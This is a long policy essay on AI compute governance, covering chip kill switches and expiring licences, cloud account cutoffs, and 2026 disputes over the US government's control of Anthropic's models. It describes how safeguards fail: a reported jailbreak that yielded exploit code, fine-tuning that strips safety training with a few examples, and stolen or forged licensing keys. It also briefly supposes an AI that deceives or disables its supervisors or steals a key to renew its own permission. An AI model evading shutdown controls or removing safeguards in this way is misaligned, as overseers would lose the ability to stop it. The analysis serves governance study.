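An international body checking compliance with an AI agreement would want to know about large training runs everywhere. It would have less reason than Nvidia or the United States to use that information for other purposes, because it would have no chips to sell and no models of its own to protect. But its member governments would have plenty of reason to do so. A government might value the inspections mostly for what they revealed about a rival's data centres, and the inspectors might be loyal to their own countries.

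*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the American record should be compulsory because it could help to verify a treaty later. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also objects to the bill's call for "periodic" inspections, since an owner who knows the date can move the evidence. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced or short-notice visits for this reason. Surprise inspections would also help the export-control agency, so on this point it needs the same thing as a treaty's inspectors.

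The United States and a treaty body would need different records of chips. The American list would cover exported chips and leave out those in the United States, which has more AI compute than any other country. A treaty body that took over the list would know a great deal about data centres in Malaysia but nothing about those in Virginia. This is a fairly clear case of built-in favour, because the list, though accurate and useful, suits a principal who wants to monitor every country except the one that made it. The treaty body could fix this by getting the United States to register its own chips, but it would have to negotiate for that, while other countries' chips would be on the list from the start.

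A treaty body would also have more use for methods that don't depend on an honest operator. Ansari mentions that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat, and that inspectors could roughly estimate computing from electricity use. These methods show that a site exists and about how big it is. To learn what happens inside, the body would need the state's cooperation, or chips with meters that both sides trusted.

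### Countries with little compute

Most countries have few AI chips and design none. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the firms that dominate the supply chain are mainly in the United States and allied countries. The governments of those countries can set the terms of monitoring because they can withhold the chips. A country with no chip industry and a single small data centre has nothing comparable to withhold, and it has no frontier developers of its own to open to inspection in exchange for inspecting another country's.

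Technical details can also make location checks less neutral. A check is informative only if a trusted server is nearby, and chip companies will naturally put their servers where most of their chips are. A data centre far from any of these servers would get slow replies, which would only narrow its location to a wide area. Even if its owner reported the location honestly, it might fail checks that a similar data centre in Singapore would pass. More servers would solve this, but someone would have to pay for them.

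O'Gara and colleagues want access to large-scale AI computing to depend on rules that democratic nations have agreed on. Putting democratic nations in charge is defensible, but it leaves many governments subject to rules they had no part in writing, and small democracies could be outvoted or not consulted.

Countries with little compute could still gain from monitoring. If American officials could verify where chips went, they would have less reason to deny them to whole regions for fear of smuggling. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to help mostly countries that are neither adversaries nor close allies of the United States, and Huizenga's amendment would have the Commerce Department recommend where it could relax export controls for chips with security mechanisms. Such a country might reasonably accept monitoring in return for being allowed to buy chips. Under the American scheme, however,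 it would supply information without receiving any. It would have a stronger position in an international body that gave every member a vote and access to the findings, because it could then learn about foreign training runs that might affect it.

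## Kill switches for chips and cloud services

A principal who learns from compute monitoring that something is wrong still needs a way to stop it. People use "kill switch" for at least four mechanisms, which differ in which machines they reach and in what happens when nobody acts.

The simplest kill switch is to end a hosted service by closing an account or withdrawing a model, as Anthropic did under the American order of June 2026. The provider can cut off a single customer and restore access within minutes, but this works only for models running on the provider's own computers.

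A second way is to cut a data centre's power or network connection. Cutting the power works even if the company inside refuses to cooperate, as long as the government can reach the building or its power lines. It also stops everything else in the building, so a hospital's records system may go down along with the dangerous model.

The other two act on the chips. A chip could disable itself when it received a genuine remote command. Or it could need a licence to run and stop when the licence expired, without any command.

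*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates data-centre controls as ready to use, while controls that depend on special chip features lack even functional prototypes. This matters for neutrality because a government can already stop an AI system on its own territory by cutting the power. A switch inside the chip adds most when the machine is hidden or in another country, so it is most useful to a government that wants to act beyond its borders.

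### How an expiring licence works

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from an American security think tank, proposes a *security module*, a hardened component that blocks an AI chip from working unless its software and licence are up to date. The most detailed design is by Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. It relies on a digital signature, which the licensing authority makes with a secret key. The chip holds a matching public key, which lets it recognise the signature but not forge one. The process goes like this:

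1. The chip's owner sends the authority the chip's identity number, and perhaps its location and what the owner wants to use it for.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a small file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence and a usage allowance.
3. The chip checks the signature and the identity number. It also checks that the serial number is higher than any it has accepted before, so that nobody can use the same licence twice.
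4. The chip starts work, and a meter subtracts each clock cycle (one tick of the chip's internal clock) from the allowance.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip looks for another licence in its memory. If it finds none, it refuses to compute until somebody supplies one.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about 6.8 days. The smaller the allowance, the sooner the authority can stop a chip by not issuing another licence. Owners could delay a shutdown by saving up licences, so Petrie suggests that the authority might demand proof that they had used the old ones before it issued more.

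A chip's hardware can limit how short the authority can make each licence. One secure way to record used licences is to burn fuses in the chip, which nobody can reset. Petrie thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If each licence took one bit and a chip had 100, weekly licences would use them all in less than two years. For the chip to last five years, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days. An authority that wanted to stop chips within a day would need different hardware.

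Petrie estimated in 2024 that a basic version could reach existing chips within a year through an update to their *firmware*, the low-level software that a chip runs when it starts. This version would be vulnerable to physical attacks, though these might be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. The idea has a precedent, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, because Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips.

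### When nobody acts

The principal has to send a remote command to stop the subject, whereas an expiring licence stops the subject unless the principal renews it. The two would have the same effect under a competent and well-meaning principal, but their effects differ if the principal lacks either quality.

A remote command is better for a surprise attack on a rival, while an expiring licence is better for steady pressure. A hostile principal can use the command to shut down a rival without warning, but somebody has to send it, and the victim can challenge that decision in court. An expiring licence gives the victim a few days' notice while the allowance runs down, but it lets the principal disguise a refusal as a delay. An official who says that an application is still under review has made no decision that the victim can appeal. The official can also attach a new condition to every renewal.

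Sometimes the principal is absent. The American government closed many of its offices for 43 days in October and November 2025 because Congress had not agreed on funding. A weekly licence would have needed renewing six times in that period, and law-abiding owners would have lost the use of their chips unless the licensing staff had kept working. If the chips instead shut down only on a remote command, they would have stayed on with nobody there to send it, including any that urgently needed stopping.

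Whether a veto keeps chips running or stops them depends on what happens by default when a multistakeholder body deadlocks. The United Nations Security Council has used a default that reversed the usual effect of a veto. Its Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, let a party to the agreement complain of serious Iranian violations. The old UN sanctions would then return unless the council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but under this rule a veto could only help bring the old ones back. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the council did not pass the resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted. The sanctions returned in September over Russian and Chinese objections, under the default that the resolution's drafters had chosen ten years earlier.

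Suppose a faction overthrows the government and is about to seize the agency that holds the keys. If the keys are used only to send stop commands, loyal officials can destroy them, and everyone's chips will go on working. If the keys are used to issue licences that chips need to keep running, destroying them would stop every chip in the country within days or weeks, so the officials have a strong reason to hand them over.

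The effect of a stolen key depends on the type of kill switch. A thief who copies the key for remote commands can stop any chip that accepts them, whereas a copied licensing key lets the thief issue licences that keep chips running. To stop other people's chips with a licensing key, the thief would also have to block the genuine licences, or perhaps get the chip to accept a forged one with a very high serial number, so that it rejects every genuine licence as out of date.

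Control of the chips also depends on who can replace the licensing authority. In Petrie's design, the authority's public key is part of the firmware, and a chip accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer could therefore issue new firmware that recognised another authority or needed no licence. Even if an international body held the licensing key, a government with power over the manufacturer could still free its own chips from that body's control. O'Gara and colleagues describe storing the public key in memory that nobody can change. This would prevent anyone from quietly substituting a new authority, but also from removing a bad one.

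### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chips

Nobody has tested these arguments on a working chip switch. The switch that two governments and a chip company argued about in 2025 may not have existed.

In May, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters about plans for a bill that would require American regulators to write rules for tracking exported AI chips and for preventing chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. The same month, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. It would require location checks within 180 days and a Commerce Department study of, among other things, ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. If the department thought such a method appropriate, it would have to make chip companies build it in.

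That summer, the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks". TRT World (2025) reports that the regulator cited the American lawmakers' demands for tracking. The regulator also said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely shutting down its chips was mature.

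Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control, according to Fortune (2025). It then published a post in English and Chinese rejecting kill switches altogether. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes that the White House had just confirmed it was considering chip tracking, and that Nvidia had estimated the halt in H20 sales would lower its revenue forecast by about $8 billion. Nvidia therefore stood to lose a lot of money if Beijing didn't believe it. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. Beijing also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so security may not have been its only reason.

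The American legislators feared that Washington could not control chips in China, while the Chinese regulator feared that it could. Both assumed the tool thesis, that the value of a switch depends on who holds it. American officials would presumably be just as alarmed by a Chinese switch in American data centres.

But the H20 dispute doesn't show that the switch would have been neutral. Nvidia is an American company and signs the firmware, so the United States could order it to build a switch, while China could not get the equivalent power over American chips. Vipra adds in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that other countries could not verify whether the United States was making chips without the controls for itself. A switch that both governments could inspect and neither could use alone would not have given the United States this one-sided power.

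Even if the legislators wanted to stop only smugglers, a manufacturer would have to put the switch in lawfully sold chips too, because it can't know which chips somebody will smuggle. A Chinese company that had followed every rule would then depend on American officials to keep using the switch only against smugglers.

Nvidia's denial can't fully settle the matter either, even if it is true, and I see no reason to doubt it. Petrie concluded from public documents that Nvidia's H100, a chip of the same generation, probably already had the hardware features needed for a basic licence. A chip with no kill switch today might therefore get one in an update. An owner could decline the update, but Petrie suggests that governments could make it compulsory, or that owners could be required to install it to keep their warranty or buy more chips.

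### Two Microsoft cases

Kill switches for hosted services already exist. In two disputes in 2025, the same company used one, or reportedly used one, for very different reasons.

In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies generally may not provide services to people under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the sanctioned official.

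These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since in both Khan lost access to Microsoft's services while the court as a whole kept them. It remains unclear who made the decision and who carried it out. If Microsoft did it, this was close to commandeering, though officials in Washington may never have had to mention Khan's email. The sanctions would have worked without Microsoft doing anything if the court cut him off to protect the rest of its service.

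The second case began in August 2025, when the Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including evidence that the Israeli defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions. Smith said that the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and that its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

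Here Microsoft was enforcing its own rules, so it was the principal as well as the operator. It gave its reasons publicly, which it had not fully done in Khan's case. But it acted only after journalists had shown it what to investigate. Smith said the reviewers had examined Microsoft's business records and not the customer's content. A company that protects its customers' privacy by not looking at their content will often not know that they are breaking its rules.

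These two cases strongly support the tool thesis. The power to disconnect a customer served American foreign policy in one case, at least indirectly, and protected people from surveillance in the other. In both, the provider was able to cut off one official or a few subscriptions without interrupting service for the rest of the organisation.

The subjects' alternatives were less equal. The Guardian, citing intelligence sources, reported that the Israeli unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud. Khan could not have switched to Amazon, because the sanctions applied to it too.

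In April 2025, Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. That promise may help if a government tries to cut off the whole continent, but it doesn't clearly cover an order to cut off one sanctioned official's email. Later that year, the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

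### A last resort

The main argument for building a kill switch is that someone may need it urgently. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes a scenario in which world leaders do little until AI has caused substantial harm, and then have to respond to an emergency. It argues that unless governments have prepared, they will find it hard to halt AI at that point, even if they want to. If the danger is an AI system that can deceive or disable its supervisors, chips that stop unless their licence is renewed are safer than chips that run until someone shuts them off.

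Some advocates want shutdowns to be automatic. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest hardware that could shut down large groups of chips when they exceed a compute threshold. Such hardware would still have a principal, because someone has to set the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect an expert panel to revise it regularly, since developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less compute. That panel would then hold much of the power to stop AI, and a government that wanted to hold back a competitor would try to influence where the panel set the threshold.

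A last resort also has to work in time. A weekly licence could leave a dangerous system running for days, and longer if its owner had saved up licences. A switch in new chips would not affect old ones, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without such mechanisms is growing quickly. A capable enough AI system might steal the licensing key and renew its own permission. Cutting the power to known data centres avoids all these problems, which weakens the emergency case for putting switches in chips. That case is stronger where data centres are hidden or a state would refuse to cut the power.

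### A single point of failure and a source of leverage

Nvidia argues in its post that a built-in switch would create a single point of failure, and lists machines that use its chips, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. CNAS partly answers this by proposing to put these mechanisms mainly on the specialised chips in data centres. A hospital's scanners would then be safe, though the cloud services it uses might not be.

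CNAS also denies that an operating licence needs an insecure back door, and it is right that a licence can be public knowledge and work offline. That addresses Nvidia's complaint about secret remote control but not the complaint about a single point of failure, because thousands of unrelated organisations would still depend on one authority and its keys. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, which would make theft harder but deadlock more likely.

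The people who hold the keys are a weak point too. Petrie mentions that an attacker could recruit an employee of the chip manufacturer to plant a back door. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reports that Congress became more likely to tighten chip controls after allegations that Nvidia's chief executive had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Foreign intelligence services already have good reasons to get close to people at companies like Nvidia, and keys that could stop chips around the world would give them another.

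A switch can also change people's behaviour without anyone using it. Suppose a country has 40,000 American AI chips and wants to buy 10,000 more each year. Today, the United States can threaten to withhold the next 10,000. If all the chips had an American switch, it could also threaten to disable the 40,000 already in the country, including those that banks and ministries relied on. The country might then vote differently at the United Nations or drop a tax on American companies, without the United States ever disabling a chip. Auditors who only counted how often the United States had used the switch would miss this influence.

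This leverage may not last. Vipra argues that hardware controls would push other countries to build their own chip industries, as American export controls have already encouraged China to do. The more often a government used its switch, or hinted that it might, the faster its customers would look for other suppliers. A government that understood this would have good reason to hold back, at least until a crisis made winning more important to it than future sales.

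Supporters can also reply that, as with location checks, the alternative may be no chip at all. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps after the sale. Some American car lenders already fit devices that stop a car from starting if the borrower misses a payment. Borrowers with poor credit accept them because they need a car and nobody else will lend to them. A country that could get advanced chips no other way might accept an American kill switch for the same reason. It would be wise to ask first how much notice it would get before the chips were shut off.

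## Controls on who may use a model

A switch in a chip stops everything the chip is running, but the developer of a hosted model can block a single country, customer or question. In 2026 the US government tried twice to overrule how Anthropic used this power. In February it demanded that the company drop its last limits on military use of its AI. In June it ordered the company to deny foreigners access to its newest models.

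### The layers

Access usually starts with an account, which may require only an email address and a credit card, or may require a passport. The provider knows less about who is using a business account, because it deals with the organisation and often can't tell which employee sent a request. If the business has built the model into its own app, the provider may know nothing about the person typing.

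A *regional block* refuses connections from certain countries. The provider looks up the connecting computer's apparent location, which a user can disguise by relaying traffic through another country. Even a correct location doesn't reveal the user's nationality, so a French engineer in Chicago looks like any other user there.

*Tiers* let a provider offer a model on different terms to customers it trusts to different degrees. Anthropic launched its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public tier, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

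Much of Fable 5's protection came from *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block the model's answer if it looks like help with an attack. Many requests are ambiguous, because finding a flaw in a program is the first step towards both repairing it and exploiting it. Anthropic set the classifiers to block ambiguous requests and also some that are probably innocent, which it calls the *safety margin*. A user who finds a minor way round the classifiers will then probably get answers only to requests in the margin. Programmers have harmless requests blocked as a result, and Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

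*Terms of use* are the customer's promises about what it will do with the model. A provider that can see the customer's requests can look for breaches and close the account. Without that access, it has only the contract to rely on. Anthropic, for example, had no technical means of enforcing its terms for the American military and could not directly see how the military used the model, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

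None of these layers restricts someone who runs open weights on their own computer. That person can also ignore the licence terms with little risk that the developer will find out. The only safeguard that comes with the weights is the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and users can remove it with further training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can remove such safeguards within minutes.

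Hosted models have a similar weakness if the provider lets customers retrain them. In an experiment that Gomes also cites, researchers undid a model's safety training through OpenAI's service with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. But a provider that notices such retraining can close the customer's account.

### The order of June 2026

The government took over decisions about who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that export controls now applied to both models. Anthropic would need a licence to supply them to anyone abroad or to any foreign person in the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. Requiring a licence for foreign persons in the United States extended the idea of a deemed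 export from a company's laboratory to its customers.

The letter covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

An administration official gave Axios the government's reasons. Another company had told officials that it could *jailbreak* Mythos, or get round its safeguards. The government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. It wanted the models locked down until it had strengthened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks. This is a respectable argument for delay, because a few weeks could matter a great deal if a new model finds flaws in government software faster than officials can repair them.

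Anthropic gives a different account, in which researchers at Amazon got Fable 5, the public version, to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. (Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models, builds rival ones, and owns at least a tenth of Anthropic through its cloud subsidiary, so its interests partly align and partly conflict with Anthropic's.) Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. It also tested at least eight other models, including some of its own older and smaller ones, and all of them could write the demonstration code.

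On the day of the order, Anthropic also objected to the way the government had acted. Officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and no details of their security concern. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model, because perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present. It does want the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

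On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. The group numbered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the government lifted the export controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

| From | Who decided on access | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
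|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic | General public | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 June | US government | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | US government | Nobody | More than 100 American companies and agencies |
| 1 July | Anthropic, in consultation with the government | General public, with a stricter classifier | American organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Anthropic made several concessions. It worked closely with the government to train a new classifier that in over 99% of cases blocks the technique Amazon reported. The classifier also flags more innocent requests during routine coding. Anthropic promised the government wider early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so officials could test them before release. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for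 joint research.

Anthropic calls these commitments rather than conditions, and some of them extend work it was already doing. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. An executive order of 2 June had deliberately kept the testing of new models voluntary, but after the export controls, a developer would be taking a risk by refusing it.

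This case comes close to testing the tool thesis. The underlying model and the access system stayed the same while the principal changed, and the off switch worked as well for the government as it would have for Anthropic. But the system could not carry out the government's order as written. Anthropic had wanted to recognise trusted partners and suspicious requests, so it had built ways to do that, but it had never built a reliable way to recognise foreigners. The result therefore depended on both the system's design and the principal.

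The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of Lutnick's letter, though. The government acted on Amazon's report, which arrived after the launch, and Anthropic might have tightened its safeguards in response to that report even without the letter.

### What a nationality check would have changed

With a reliable nationality check, Anthropic could have kept both models available to its American users. Such a check would have been hard to build, because Anthropic would have had to rely on employers to check their staff and on app makers to check their customers. Under the usual rules for deemed exports, which exempt permanent residents, a foreign passport would not have been enough to show that a user had to be excluded. The law firm Greenberg Traurig nevertheless advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such controls (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to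 Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

If companies build these controls, whoever later directs the companies will inherit the controls. Suppose a provider has recorded the citizenship of each of its ten million users. A government that wanted to suspend all the users from one country would only have to tell the provider which country. It could do this to enforce sanctions or to put pressure on an ally in a trade dispute. It could also demand the list of users and their citizenship, which would be useful to any intelligence service looking for foreigners of a particular nationality.

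The lack of a check gave foreigners some protection. The government could not cut them off from Fable 5 without also cutting off American companies, which can lobby Congress and whose employees can vote. The order lasted 18 days. It might well have lasted longer if it had affected only foreigners, although the government had talked of weeks from the start. The sequence in which customers regained access fits this reading. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners and some domestic ones.

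But this protection has serious drawbacks. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom had given no cause for concern. The security teams using Mythos 5 lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers did. A principal with only a blunt control might also wait too long to use it in a real emergency.

As a compromise, a separate identity service could check a user's passport and tell the provider only whether the user counts as American. With such a service, the provider could have obeyed the June order without collecting a list that singled out Indians or Iranians. It would still have divided its users into Americans and everyone else, which is the division that worries America's allies.

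The dispute ended with a better classifier, which sorts requests instead of people. Sorting requests is much closer to the government's stated concern, but it only partly avoids the main fault of the original Wassenaar rules, because defenders and attackers still ask for similar things.

Classifiers can also serve a new principal. The government was worried about behaviour that Anthropic considered routine defensive work, so in less than three weeks Anthropic trained the new classifier to block it. If a government could compel a company to block questions about strikes or elections, the company could probably train a classifier for that just as quickly. Fable 5 notifies users when it blocks a request and passes it to an older model, so they would notice the change, but a company ordered to keep quiet could remove the notice.

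A shared standard might have prevented some of the trouble in June. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. In the current proposal, a jailbreak scores higher if it:

- gives users abilities well beyond those of existing tools;
- works for many kinds of attack;
- takes little effort to turn into a real attack;
- is easy for other people to find.

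The technique in Amazon's report would presumably have scored low on the first of these, since older models could do the same things. A government that had already accepted the scale would have found it harder to justify the order. But the companies named as drafting the scale all sell AI models or access to them, so they gain from low scores. A multistakeholder body could include people with the opposite interest, such as those who run hospitals and power grids and would suffer from an attack. It would still need to score a new jailbreak within hours, and such bodies are rarely that fast.

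### The reaction abroad

The G7 leaders met a few days after the order. Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) reported that Western allies arrived unsettled and that the cut-off had strengthened the case for European technology that does not depend on the United States. At the summit, American and European leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that might have guaranteed some allies access.

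In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Center for European Policy Analysis, 2026), Reiners thinks the fears were overblown and describes the order as a knee-jerk response to an alleged jailbreak, made with the only tool the administration had. Reiners argues that a government that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it than telling its most profitable companies to shut off their services.

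Reiners is probably right about the motive. The order treated all foreigners alike, came with no known demand on any ally, and hurt Americans as well. But this doesn't settle what a later government might do. European officials learned that one letter on a Friday afternoon could cut off their companies by the evening. They could draw conclusions from that even if they didn't believe Washington was threatening them.

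The argument about self-destruction also depends on how narrowly a government can target a shutdown. A developer loses a fortune when its model is shut off worldwide, but would lose very little if it were shut off only in Denmark. A regional block would stop most people there from using the model, and it needs no nationality check.

Reiners also points to a worrying exchange in late June, when the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign and first asked for guaranteed access to American AI technology. He did not get even an informal promise. Reiners thinks the American government wants its allies to rely on its technology while keeping the right to exploit that reliance, and recommends that it offer guarantees. These would help, but the next administration might not honour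 them.

### Open weights as a way out

Europeans who want AI that Washington can't switch off can already download Chinese models. Reiners expects models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi to be very tempting, because they perform comparably to American ones and cost much less to run. Kimi K2.7 was among the models that could find the flaws in Amazon's report and produce the demonstration, so for that task the June order withheld from foreigners something they could get elsewhere.

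Kimi could not have replaced the American models for every task. Anthropic says Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. A bank that lost access to it could use Kimi for ordinary programming, but would be less able to find weaknesses in its own systems. Users of a downloaded model also have no guarantee of a successor, because the Chinese developer or the Chinese government could decide to stop publishing new ones.

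Open weights do less to free countries with few chips from outside control. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, only 30 of which had the processors AI needs. Other countries can run smaller versions of open-weight models on ordinary servers, but they need imported chips or rented computing for the largest ones. That makes them subject to export controls, and perhaps one day to switches built into the chips.

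Gomes argues that if governments restrict access without offering an alternative that somebody can oversee, people will switch to one that nobody can. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This supports Gomes only loosely, because ignoring an employer's ban is much easier than replacing a national supplier. But the general point is sound, because when a user moves from Fable 5 to a downloaded model, Anthropic can no longer block a dangerous request and the government has no company to give orders to.

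### The Pentagon and its supplier

The American government wanted tighter control in June, but in its other dispute with Anthropic it wanted a restriction removed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Their terms of use were looser than the public's and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses".

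Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would conduct deadly operations by itself. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems for fear of sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential.

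Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

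The department issued formal designations under two different statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in two different courts. The results so far conflict:

- **California.** Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures provisionally in March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had not shown a supply-chain risk as the statute defines one. Her order left the department free to choose another supplier.
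- **Washington.** In April the federal appeals court there refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to grant one. Morse thinks the full court will probably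 rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### Whether Anthropic could have disabled Claude

The court filings show that the government gave this fear as its main reason for the designation. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations if the company felt that the military had crossed its red lines.

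Anthropic answered that it had no such power. Once its model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or read what users type. The model doesn't change by itself. Each new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

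The government offered no evidence against this and stopped relying on the claim about disabling Claude mid-operation. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivering it. This is harder to rule out, because tests reveal only the behaviour that testers think to provoke. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that AI models are too enormous and opaque for the department to evaluate like a piece of hardware.

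Lin was not persuaded, because the department already tested each model extensively, it had not shown that its tests were inadequate, and other suppliers could do the same thing. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, found that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. The judges applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about how far the government may act on distrust of a supplier without evidence of sabotage.

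The two disputes with Anthropic show that a supplier's power to switch off a model depends largely on who controls the computers it runs on. In June the company switched off its newest commercial models for everyone in a single evening. It could not have done the same to the Claude models on the Pentagon's systems. A government that fears being cut off can remove most of the danger by running the model on its own machines, provided the supplier will deliver it. Most foreign customers lack this protection because they use models on somebody else's servers. The Pentagon had it and distrusted its supplier anyway, much as China's regulator distrusted Nvidia.

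The department had reasons to fight hard over the terms even though Anthropic couldn't enforce them. If it broke its contract, it would risk a lawsuit or a leak, and might not get the next model. Michael also pointed to a meeting in December 2025 at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. He took this offer of an exception as a claim to the right to approve military operations.

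### Who should set the limits

Hegseth defended the government's position on democratic grounds, writing that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes a more careful version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of an essential military system, the government can't be sure the system will be available. Thayer thinks Lin gave this too little weight.

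The argument is strong for combat. Commanders need to know in advance what their equipment will do, and a company that can forbid one lawful use may later forbid another, perhaps after a sale or a change of chief executive. The argument is weaker for surveillance of Americans, because voters are supposed to control elected officials and can do so less easily if those officials can watch them all. An "all lawful uses" standard also protects people only as well as the law does, and Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind.

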